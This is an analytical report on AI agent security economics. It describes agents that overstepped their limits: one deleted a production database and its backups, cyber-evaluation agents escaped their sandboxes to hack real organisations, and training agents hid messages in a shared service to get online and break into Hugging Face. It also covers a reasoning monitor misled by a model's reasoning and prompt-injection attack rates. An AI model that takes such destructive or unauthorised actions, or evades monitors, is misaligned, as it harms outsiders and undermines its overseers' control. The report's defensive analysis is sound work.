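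PocketOS, a startup, lost its data in a different way in April 2026. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes a coding agent, running on a Claude Opus model, that came across a key in the code it was scanning during a routine task. The agent used the key to reach the production database, then deleted the database and the backups in nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to step in.

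The key was in a file the agent could read, so a team taking an inventory also has to search the agent's files for working credentials. If PocketOS had stored its backups where that key could not delete them, the agent would still have deleted the database, but the company could have restored it. Storing backups this way lowers D in the formula without changing M.

Agents can also leak what they find. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that when a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, it read all the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords.

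No attacker was involved, so a model that resisted every injection could have done the same thing. An action classifier might have helped, because such classifiers are best at catching clearly dangerous commands like deleting a production database.

### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026 The Information reported an incident at Meta. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without checking with the colleague. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see.

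The agent overreached by posting without permission, and Meta could have prevented that by letting it write only drafts. But the leak might still have happened, because if the colleague had read the draft and found it sensible, they would have approved the same advice. Giving technical advice was the agent's job, and no permission setting can allow good advice while blocking bad advice.

The system needed a limit on the employee's change rather than on the agent. A system that holds user data can block wider access until a second person approves it, regardless of who suggested the change. A more capable model might also have given a better answer, but resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference.

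### Cybersecurity tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack. A common exercise is capture the flag, in which an agent breaks into a practice machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The testers switch off safeguards that would block this, to find out the most the model can do. In the summer of 2026, four organisations disclosed that agents in tests like these had acted against real companies or people.

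#### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so it was available. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's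 application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search, and had revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. The later study reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

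Even under the new diagnosis, isolation is still the fix that would have helped most. Claude got out through an open connection without having to defeat any barrier, so Anthropic is probably right that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. Better models would have reduced the harm by less. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent may overstate how often they would act this way against a real company.

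Anthropic suggested in July that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But the later finding that Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence casts doubt on whether instructions alone would have been enough for that model.

Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The cyberattack filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. This result is a good argument for the design of Claude Code's classifier, which never receives the agent's explanations.

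Meta's incident seems to have been very similar. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* relays a report that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Much less is known about this case than about the others. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), but does not appear to have published one yet. Since Irregular built the tests in which both companies' incidents occurred, the five incidents are closer to one repeated mistake than to five independent failures of isolation.

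#### OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out of their sandbox. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had tested the sandbox and had not given it internet access. But agents could install software through a shared package service that was connected to the internet, so anyone able to misuse the service could reach the internet too.

In May and June, agents in training learned to leave each other messages in the package service and to make it send requests to the internet for them. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. When the service broke down in early July, the people who handled the outage didn't know what that team's observations meant. They rebuilt the service, and by July 8 agents had found new ways to leave messages and get online.

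The agents were working on a difficult hacking test and went looking for its answers. They found login details that users of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed. They used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on dozens of its servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own security alert. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of an AI evaluation organisation and a contractor from Redwood Research, also describes a multi-day hack that agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

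In this case there was a limit, but the agents were skilled enough to defeat it. The best single change would have been to cut the package service's internet connection and supply approved software in advance, though this would have been less convenient. OpenAI has since built controls meant to prevent agents from reaching the internet by compromising just one service.

Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, so OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying a broken task and stopping safely. An ordinary deployment can do something similar with little effort. If the invoice agent can mark an invoice as "unable to process" and move on, it has less reason to find a way around a missing purchase order.

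OpenAI reports that using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. If that holds outside this test, ordinary products are much safer than the tests suggest. But OpenAI devised the measurement after the incident, and the word "can" suggests that the figure comes from a favourable case. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous too, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the investigation.

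#### The UK AI Security Institute

In the British case, nobody had set the relevant limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

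The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The maintainer was judging one change to a project they knew well, which allows much better human review than clicking through the fiftieth permission prompt. AISI's security team also noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

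A list of permitted download sites would probably have prevented most of this, though it would have made the test less realistic. The list would also have to separate downloading from posting, because the attack on the software project took place on GitHub, an obvious site to include given the many tools available there.

### Good injection scores did not prevent overreach

Two models appear both in AISI's tests and in Anthropic's July comparison on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and their order is reversed.

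| Model | Subverted within 15 tries (Gray Swan's benchmark) | Runs with unsanctioned actions (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 1 of 35 (3%) |

The 21 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because there were few runs and they weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Even so, a buyer who had chosen Mythos 5 for its resistance to injection would have got the model that overreached far more often in this test.

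Agents that read each other's messages are a partial exception. During the OpenAI incident, one agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The message was untrusted content and had the same effect as an injection, although no human attacker was involved. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions of this kind. For a company that runs several agents together, that training should lower M as well as p.

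### The chance that a limit is not really there

In eight of the nine cases, a limit on the agent itself would have prevented the harm or closed the gap. The exception is Meta's internal agent, whose job included the harmful act. The invoice agent has the same weakness. It must be allowed to pay matched invoices, and only a separate record of deliveries could show that the goods never arrived.

The eight cases don't show that narrowing can be relied on, though. In four of them, somebody believed that the necessary limit was already in place. Lemkin had declared a freeze, OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and Anthropic and Meta thought that their tests were offline. A team that counts on a limit should allow for the chance that it isn't there. If a limit would cut the loss by a fraction b when it works, and the chance that it works is s, the share of the loss that remains on average is

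**1 − s·b**

Suppose a payment cap would cut losses by 99 percent, but there is a one in ten chance that someone has set it up wrongly and it prevents nothing. Expected losses are then 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 11 percent of what they would be without the cap, instead of 1 percent. Tightening the cap so that it cuts losses by 99.9 percent only lowers this to about 10 percent. Checking the original cap, so that the chance of an error falls to one in a hundred, lowers it to about 2 percent.

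A simple check is to use the agent's own credentials and environment to try what the limits should forbid. For the invoice agent, that means trying to open an outside web page, change a supplier's bank details, and make a payment above the cap to a test account. The check is worth repeating whenever the set-up changes. Anthropic lists a check of every internet connection among the steps that could have prevented its incidents.

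A check like this won't find unknown flaws, such as those OpenAI's agents exploited. How much that matters depends on the deployment. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to carry out a cyberattack, and that seems reasonable for an agent that pays invoices. But sandbox software has flaws, and models are getting better at finding them. For the most serious losses, a company would do better to rely on a limit the agent has no technical way to reach, such as a daily cap that the bank enforces.

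### What the incident record leaves out

Demonstrations of attacks are much easier to find than recorded losses, because researchers gain from publishing an attack while a company that has lost money to one usually gains from keeping quiet. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents, each in a different way, within about ten days in July. A published weakness may also never lead to an attack, more because of attackers' incentives than because of the weakness itself.

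The losses that do become public are probably unrepresentative. A copied database is easier to overlook than a deleted one because it still works normally. Suppose people notice 90 percent of deletions and 10 percent of thefts, and the record contains 10 deletions and 2 thefts. There would actually have been about 11 deletions and 20 thefts. The small number of confirmed thefts through prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, especially since neither of the companies that Anthropic reached had noticed a break-in.

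More cases came to light in July and August 2026 partly because people were searching harder. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the last incident it found was the earliest, dating from January. It later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Such results help to estimate how common the problem is, but an initial scan can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did, and few organisations publish searches that found nothing.

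*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it benefits when the danger looks large. Even if every case is genuine, the list doesn't include the number of agents that ran without trouble, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. News accounts also contain plain errors. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS case, which could lead readers to blame the wrong company for a missing limit.

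Safeguards leave little record of the harm they prevent. When a payment system refuses a forged request, the only trace may be a line in a log. This makes both routes look less effective than they are, and makes it hard to tell which one is preventing the harm.

A company can partly make up for this by keeping its own record. For the invoice agent, the record would include each email the probe flagged, each payment the system refused, each action staff had to reverse, and the total number of invoices processed. Asking the four questions about each entry would show whether the company's trouble comes mostly from attackers or from the agent's own mistakes. The company could also use the total to calculate how often incidents occur, which it can't do from public lists.

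## What security economics says about who should invest

A company that keeps its own incident record can estimate the yearly cost of its agents' failures. It then has to decide how much to spend on preventing them and which measures to leave to the model's developer. Economists have studied both questions for ordinary computer security since the early 2000s.

### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting one set of information, such as its accounts-payable ledger. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds before the firm spends anything more. W is the loss the firm would expect if every attack succeeded, and S(z) is the chance of success that remains after it spends z. The expected loss starts at v·W, so the net benefit of spending z is

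**(v − S(z))·W − z**

The model assumes that each extra dollar lowers S by less than the one before. The firm should stop spending when one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

A simple curve with falling returns is S(z) = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The table uses the paper's values of W = $400,000 and α = 0.00001, with v = 50 percent.

| Spending | Chance an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Loss plus spending |
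|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $20,000 | 41.7% | $166,700 | $186,700 |
| $41,400 | 35.4% | $141,400 | $182,800 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The best amount to spend is about $41,400, or 21 percent of the original expected loss. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach but leaves the firm no better off than spending nothing. If v were below 25 percent, even the first dollar spent would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

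Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of curves, including this one, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. In the second family, very weak systems are extremely expensive to protect. With the same W and α, spending on a system is worthwhile only when v is between roughly 10 and 70 percent, so the weakest system is not always the best one to spend money on.

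### Where agents strain the model

The 37 percent result depends on the shape of the curve, so it isn't a reliable ceiling for an agent's security budget. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending up to 50 percent. Loosening one technical condition can bring the figure arbitrarily close to 100 percent. In those extreme cases, returns on spending barely fall until the danger is gone.

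A limit on an agent can have a fixed cost and remove a danger completely. If $90,000 of software work would remove a tool that causes $100,000 of expected loss, the work is worth doing, even though it costs 90 percent of that loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result assumes no such fixed costs. The 37 percent rule seems more useful as a warning about adding a tenth filter than as a reason to reject a limit that would end a danger completely.

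The model also treats the size of the loss as fixed, so the firm can spend money only on lowering v. A payment cap, however, reduces the loss itself. If a cap cut W in the example from $400,000 to $100,000, the best amount to spend on lowering v would fall to zero.

It is also hard to estimate v, and Gordon and Loeb say there is no simple procedure for it. Anthropic's published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 5 ranged from 0.2 to 91 percent, depending on the test. With those two rates, the best budget in the example is either nothing or about $91,000. A team would learn more by finding out which rate is closer to its own than by refining the formula.

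Finally, the model assumes a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and it excludes catastrophic losses. A company that one bad transfer could bankrupt should spend more than the amount the model gives as optimal.

### Who pays and who benefits

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm that pays for protection also bears the loss. With agents, one party often pays and another bears the loss. The developer trains the model once to resist subversion, and every customer benefits. A payment cap protects only the company that sets it, but that company, unlike the developer, knows what its ordinary invoices look like and which losses it could survive.

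Suppose 1,000 companies each expect to lose $2,000 a year to prompt injection, and the model's developer could halve those losses by spending $500,000 on extra training. The training would save the companies $1 million a year in total, but no single company would pay more than $1,000 a year for it. The developer will pay for the training only if it can recover the cost through higher prices or more customers.

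Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when several parties contribute to security and each considers only its own costs and benefits, the outcome depends on how their efforts combine. The examples here apply his three cases to agents.

| What security depends on | Example with agents | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of everyone's efforts | Customers and the developer all collect attacks for training | The party with the most to gain per dollar, while the others free ride |
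| The lowest effort | Several companies' agents share a supplier database, and an attacker needs to subvert only one | Everyone, but only up to the level that suits the party with the least to gain per dollar |
| The highest effort | Either the model resists the false bank details or the payment system blocks them | The party with the most to gain per dollar, while the others free ride |

The redirected payment is close to the last case, because either defence alone can stop it. Each side is therefore tempted to rely on the other. A developer can tell customers to restrict their agents, and a customer can assume that a well-tested model needs no restrictions. Varian shows that when one party provides all the protection, it provides too little, because it ignores what the others would gain.

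Developers do invest in security themselves. OpenAI spent heavily on GPT-Red, and developers now compete on robustness scores. But no developer can set the invoice agent's payment cap, so a company that waits for better models will still have no cap.

### Misplaced incentives

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. Its main example is cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Countries differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the difference is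 in the direction the theory predicts.

In several agent incidents, the harm fell on outsiders rather than the company running the agent. Cline could have taken the command line away from its bug-sorting agent, but its users ended up with an unwanted program on their computers. OpenAI's test agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. Anderson notes that people who would pay $100 to protect their own computer might not pay $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon. A company that plans only for its own losses will probably spend too little on limits that protect others, such as restrictions on outgoing connections.

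Buyers also have trouble judging quality. In an example Anderson borrows from the economist George Akerlof, half the used cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Likewise, if customers can't tell a robust model from a fragile one, developers have less reason to pay for robustness.

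Independent tests help, but it matters who pays for them. Anderson describes a system of security certificates in which the seller chose and paid the evaluator, and so had a reason to pick the most lenient one. Published prompt-injection scores mostly come from developers or from tests they commission or choose to report. A company spending heavily on agents could pay for its own test, or share the cost with others in its industry.

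### One attack, many deployments

Companies that use the same model can suffer losses together, as Nagaraj and Lee warned. Gordon and Loeb list correlated risks among the things they did not model.

If 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $50,000, their expected total loss is $500,000 a year. If the losses are independent, about 10 companies suffer one in a typical year, and more than 20 do so in fewer than one year in 500. If instead an attack works on either every company or none, the expected total is still $500,000 a year, but on average the companies lose $50 million in one year out of 100 and nothing in the other 99.

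Local limits can weaken this link. If differences in tools, caps and permitted recipients stop the attack at four out of five companies, the bad year costs $10 million. Switching some companies to another model has a more limited benefit, because attacks that beat a strong model often also work on other models, as those on Claude Opus 4.5 did in Gray Swan's competition.

This only works if the limits differ between companies. If all 1,000 companies accept one vendor's default settings, one mistake in those settings exposes all of them. Irregular's misconfigured tests caused incidents at both Anthropic and Meta in this way.

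Sharing a model also lets the developer fix a weakness for everyone at once. For a company with only one agent, the correlation doesn't change the expected loss. It matters much more to a company that runs hundreds of agents on one model, and to anyone who insures many such companies.

### Why most weaknesses go unexploited

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although security advice often assumes that an attacker will find whatever weakness exists. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that this is because someone who attacks large numbers of people needs to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally let an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

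If an attempt costs the attacker a, succeeds with probability p and brings in G when it does, it pays only when

**p·G > a**

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that require work for each victim. Attackers who use the second kind have to find victims worth more than average. A hidden command sent to a million mailboxes costs little per victim. A fake invoice for a real order takes research, so a fraudster would choose companies that visibly pay large bills.

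Figures on software flaws fit this account. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security data company VulnCheck, counts 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from 2.7 percent in late 2023. The 495 include older flaws, and attackers may still exploit more of the new ones, so the percentage is not the share of newly published flaws that attackers exploited.

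The number of newly exploited flaws still rose by 10 percent compared with the previous six months. The percentage fell because publications rose by 45 percent. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar gap from Cisco's security researchers, with publications up 105 percent in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws up 37 percent.

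Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that exploitation concentrates in a small group of flaws with serious consequences, so the invoice team shouldn't assume its own chance of being attacked is 1.4 percent. An agent that reads strangers' email and can move money would be an attractive target, whereas one that sorts lunch menus probably would not.

### When attempts become cheap

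Automation lowers a, the cost of an attempt. Suppose a tailored fake invoice has a 0.5 percent chance of earning a fraudster $2,000, which makes each attempt worth $10. If the research and writing take an hour of a person's time at $30, the attack loses money. If a language model does the same work for $1, the attack is profitable, and so are attacks on thousands of smaller companies that were not worth an hour of anyone's time. GPT-Red has already shown that a model can write and refine working injections without human help.

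Varian's model of an attacker and a defender suggests the change could be abrupt. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost of effort, relative to what the defender stands to lose, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to the possible gain. Otherwise the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. A fall in the attacker's cost can therefore move a company from the first situation to the second, even if its defences stay the same. The model is very simple, but it is a good reason not to treat N, the number of hostile attempts, as fixed.

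Robustness is also a weaker deterrent when attempts are cheap. In the test by Guo and colleagues, training and a monitor together raised the number of attempts per broken task from about 90 to about 600. That adds about $510 to the attacker's cost if each attempt costs $1, but only about $5.10 if each costs one cent, which would do little to discourage someone expecting to steal $2,000. A cap that reduces the possible theft to $200 cuts the attacker's expected haul by $1,800 regardless of the cost per attempt. The extra attempts may still help the defender if failed ones are noticeable and someone is watching for them.

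Defenders can automate too, but Anderson gives a reason to doubt that they will find every weakness first. He imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which a tester would find once in a billion hours on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours should find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only about a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's flaw. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10 percent, which don't follow from his assumptions, but his point survives the correction.)

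Anderson suggests two solutions that resemble the two ways of protecting agents. A single fix may remove a whole class of flaws, as training does if it generalises to attacks nobody has tried. Or engineers can make the security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly, such as a short rule that limits which accounts an agent may pay. Anderson doubted that software companies would choose the second solution, because it would make applications harder to build. Companies have a similar reason to avoid restricting their agents, since restrictions make them less useful.

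So far, the evidence on cheap attacks is mixed. Of 1,061 software flaws that Garrity attributes to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. But the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how attackers exploited five flaws in a medical records system within 24 hours of the flaws receiving official numbers. VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days from only 12 internet addresses. Those attacks were on conventional software, so they don't establish how soon criminals will do the same to agents.

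### The cost of users' time

Security measures also take up the time of people who would never have been attacked. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice, because following it takes everyone's time every day and only a few people become victims each year.

Herley gives the example of an attack that affects 1 percent of users a year, with each victim losing 10 hours. Averaged over all users, that is 6 minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. He also calculated that if people spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the cost of their time would be about 100 times all the losses from fake websites.

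Approval requests for agents can fail the same test. If 200 employees each answer 20 requests a day, at 8 seconds per request, they spend about 2,200 hours a year answering them. At $45 an hour, that costs the company $100,000. If the employees stop 14 percent of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the requests pay for themselves only if all the harmful actions together would otherwise cost more than about $700,000 a year.

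Herley's argument has a gap when the user is an employee. A clerk who approves everything saves time, while the company or its customers bear any loss, so ignoring the requests can be sensible for the clerk but bad for the company. But where a payment cap and a daily check would each prevent the same loss, Herley's reasoning strongly favours the cap, because it needs little attention once set.

### Whether safer models lead to wider access

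People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. If a developer halves the success rate of attacks and a company responds by letting its agent handle twice as much money, N·p·L stays the same, but the overreach term, M·D, increases because each mistake can cost twice as much.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code and the survey Zorz described both suggest that people are granting agents more freedom. It is much less clear that safer models caused this, because agents also became more useful over the same period and people got used to them.

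Anthropic's auto mode is a more direct case, since the company used the classifier's test results to justify fewer approvals by default. Wider access is reasonable if the extra work is worth more than the extra risk. But it would be a mistake to widen access because an agent scores well on prompt injection tests, without asking what it could now do by accident.

A large company could test for risk compensation by showing a randomly chosen half of its teams the latest injection score for their model before they set their agents' permissions, then comparing the permissions the two halves grant.

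### Liability and insurance

The cash-machine example suggests that the law should place losses on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. That is probably the developer when the loss comes from a planted command that any customer's agent might obey, and probably the company that granted the agent's permissions when the loss comes from one the agent never needed.

Many losses involve both parties. Varian shows that a negligence rule can then give each party the right incentive. A court sets a standard of due care, and a party that falls short of it pays for the failure. For a company deploying an agent, the standard might include an up-to-date inventory and a tested payment cap. The result assumes that the court knows the right level of care, which seems optimistic while engineers still disagree about it.

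Companies can also try to pass the loss to an insurer, but that is becoming harder. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers haven't checked their cover. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Correlated losses may be one reason insurers are cautious. An insurer that covered all 1,000 companies in the earlier example could collect premiums for decades and then face a $50 million bill.

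Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) notes that insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack. A policy that pays only for break-ins might not cover the unauthorised subscription renewal, because there was no intruder and the agent used credentials the company had given it.

The invoice team could describe the redirected payment and the subscription renewal to its insurer and ask for written confirmation of whether each would be covered. It should also ask whether the cover depends on particular controls. If the company told its insurer that a clerk approves every payment and later let the agent pay on its own, the insurer might have grounds to refuse a claim.

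## Working out where the next unit of effort helps most

Regardless of its insurance coverage, the company has to decide whether to spend its next month of work making the model more robust or tightening the limits on what the agent can do. The better choice depends on how much harm each would prevent, given the protections already in place.

### A browser test of both routes

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which in July 2026 tested models as browser agents in Claude Cowork, one of its products. Anthropic used 129 simulated environments that it had kept out of training. Professional testers wrote the attacks, the agent always saw them, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. The attacker had ten tries in each environment.

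Each model ran once without outside safeguards and once with auto mode, which combines injection probes on what the agent reads and an action classifier on what it tries to do. The table covers models using extended thinking.

| Model | Successful tries, no safeguards | Environments broken, of 129 | Successful tries, auto mode | Environments broken, of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
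| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

Out of 1,000 tries on Opus 4.8, about 315 would succeed. Upgrading to Opus 5 would prevent 278 of those, and turning on auto mode instead would prevent 314. With auto mode already on, upgrading would prevent at most about one more.

An earlier browser test by Anthropic produced the same ranking. Attacks succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against the older Sonnet 4 with improved safeguards, and 8.0 percent of the time against the newer Opus 4.5 on its own.

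These results favour putting safeguards around a browser agent before upgrading its model, but they don't settle the choice between robustness and narrowing, because auto mode combines the two. Anthropic didn't publish browser results for the probes or the classifier alone, so outsiders can't tell which contributed more. It also didn't report how many legitimate tasks auto mode blocked in this test.

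Zero successes in 129 environments is also weaker evidence than it looks. If attacks could succeed in 2.3 percent of environments like these, a test of this size would still find none about one time in 20. The difference between one broken environment and none could easily be chance, so the test can't show whether Opus 5 adds anything to auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rightly notes that the zero holds only with auto mode on, but "solved" overstates the result.

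Nobody seems to have adapted the attacks to auto mode either. Anthropic called the test adaptive in July, but when it reran the test with 110 environments in September, it explained that the attacks had been developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to later models. They probably suited Opus 4.8, which is closely related to Opus 4.7, better than Opus 5, and this would exaggerate the benefit of upgrading. The result for auto mode may also be too good, because the testers never had to find a way past it.

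A stronger attacker can succeed far more often. In Gray Swan's coding tests against Opus 5 with probes running, the older version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, succeeded in 0.39 percent of tries, and the newer version succeeded in 18.21 percent. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) writes that a security researcher reported getting past Claude Code's auto mode in most of his tries. Both he and the researcher recommend a sandbox with restricted network access.

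In the AgentDojo results from Ma and colleagues, however, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped more attacks than putting Progent's policies around GPT-4o-mini. Which route looks better therefore depends heavily on the models and safeguards compared.

### The invoice agent in dollars

Both of those comparisons count successful attacks, but a payment cap mainly reduces what each success costs. To compare a cap with a better model, the company has to convert everything into money. The figures here are invented, and cover one year:

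- The agent receives 10 hostile emails (N).
- Each has a 3 percent chance of success (p).
- A success costs $200,000 on average (L).
- The agent overreaches twice (M).
- Each overreach costs $20,000 on average (D).

The formula gives an expected harm H of $100,000, with $60,000 from attacks (10 × 0.03 × $200,000) and $40,000 from overreach (2 × $20,000).

If the company could buy a model ten times as robust, p would fall to 0.3 percent and the cost of attacks to $6,000. Overreach would still cost $40,000, for a total of $46,000. A tenfold improvement is plausible, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 differed by more than a factor of ten on a single try in Gray Swan's July benchmark.

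Alternatively, the company could add limits that cut both L and D by 80 percent, such as a daily cap and a rule that every payment needs a purchase order. Attacks would then cost $12,000 and overreach would cost $8,000, for a total of $20,000. With both the better model and the limits, the total would be $9,200.

### When limits are worth their cost

The limits prevent $80,000 of harm and the better model prevents $54,000. If the company can buy only one, the limits are the better choice unless their yearly cost, including lost work, exceeds the model's by $26,000 or more.

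The same comparison works with other figures. Let A be the expected cost of attacks and O the expected cost of overreach before any change. If the better model cuts p by a fraction a, and the limits cut L and D by a fraction b, the limits are the better single purchase when

**cost of limits − cost of model < (b − a)·A + b·O**

Here the right-hand side is (0.8 − 0.9) × $60,000 + 0.8 × $40,000, which is $26,000.

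Most companies can buy both, so they also need to know what each adds to the other.

| Measure | Harm prevented if bought alone | Harm prevented if the other is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | $54,000 | $10,800 |
| Limits | $80,000 | $36,800 |

Limits that cost less than $36,800 a year are worth having whether or not the company upgrades its model. Above $80,000, they are never worth having. Between those amounts, they are worth having only if the company doesn't upgrade. The corresponding amounts for the upgrade are $10,800 and $54,000.

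A better model may cost very little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection better than Opus 5 and costs 40 percent less to run on typical workloads. A company using Opus 5 might therefore save money by upgrading, though it would have to repeat its tests.

According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 is also much less likely than other recent models to act outside its boundaries. If a new model halved M as well as cutting p tenfold, expected harm would be $26,000, only $6,000 more than with the limits. But Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in its comparison, which matters to a company worried about its own staff misusing an agent.

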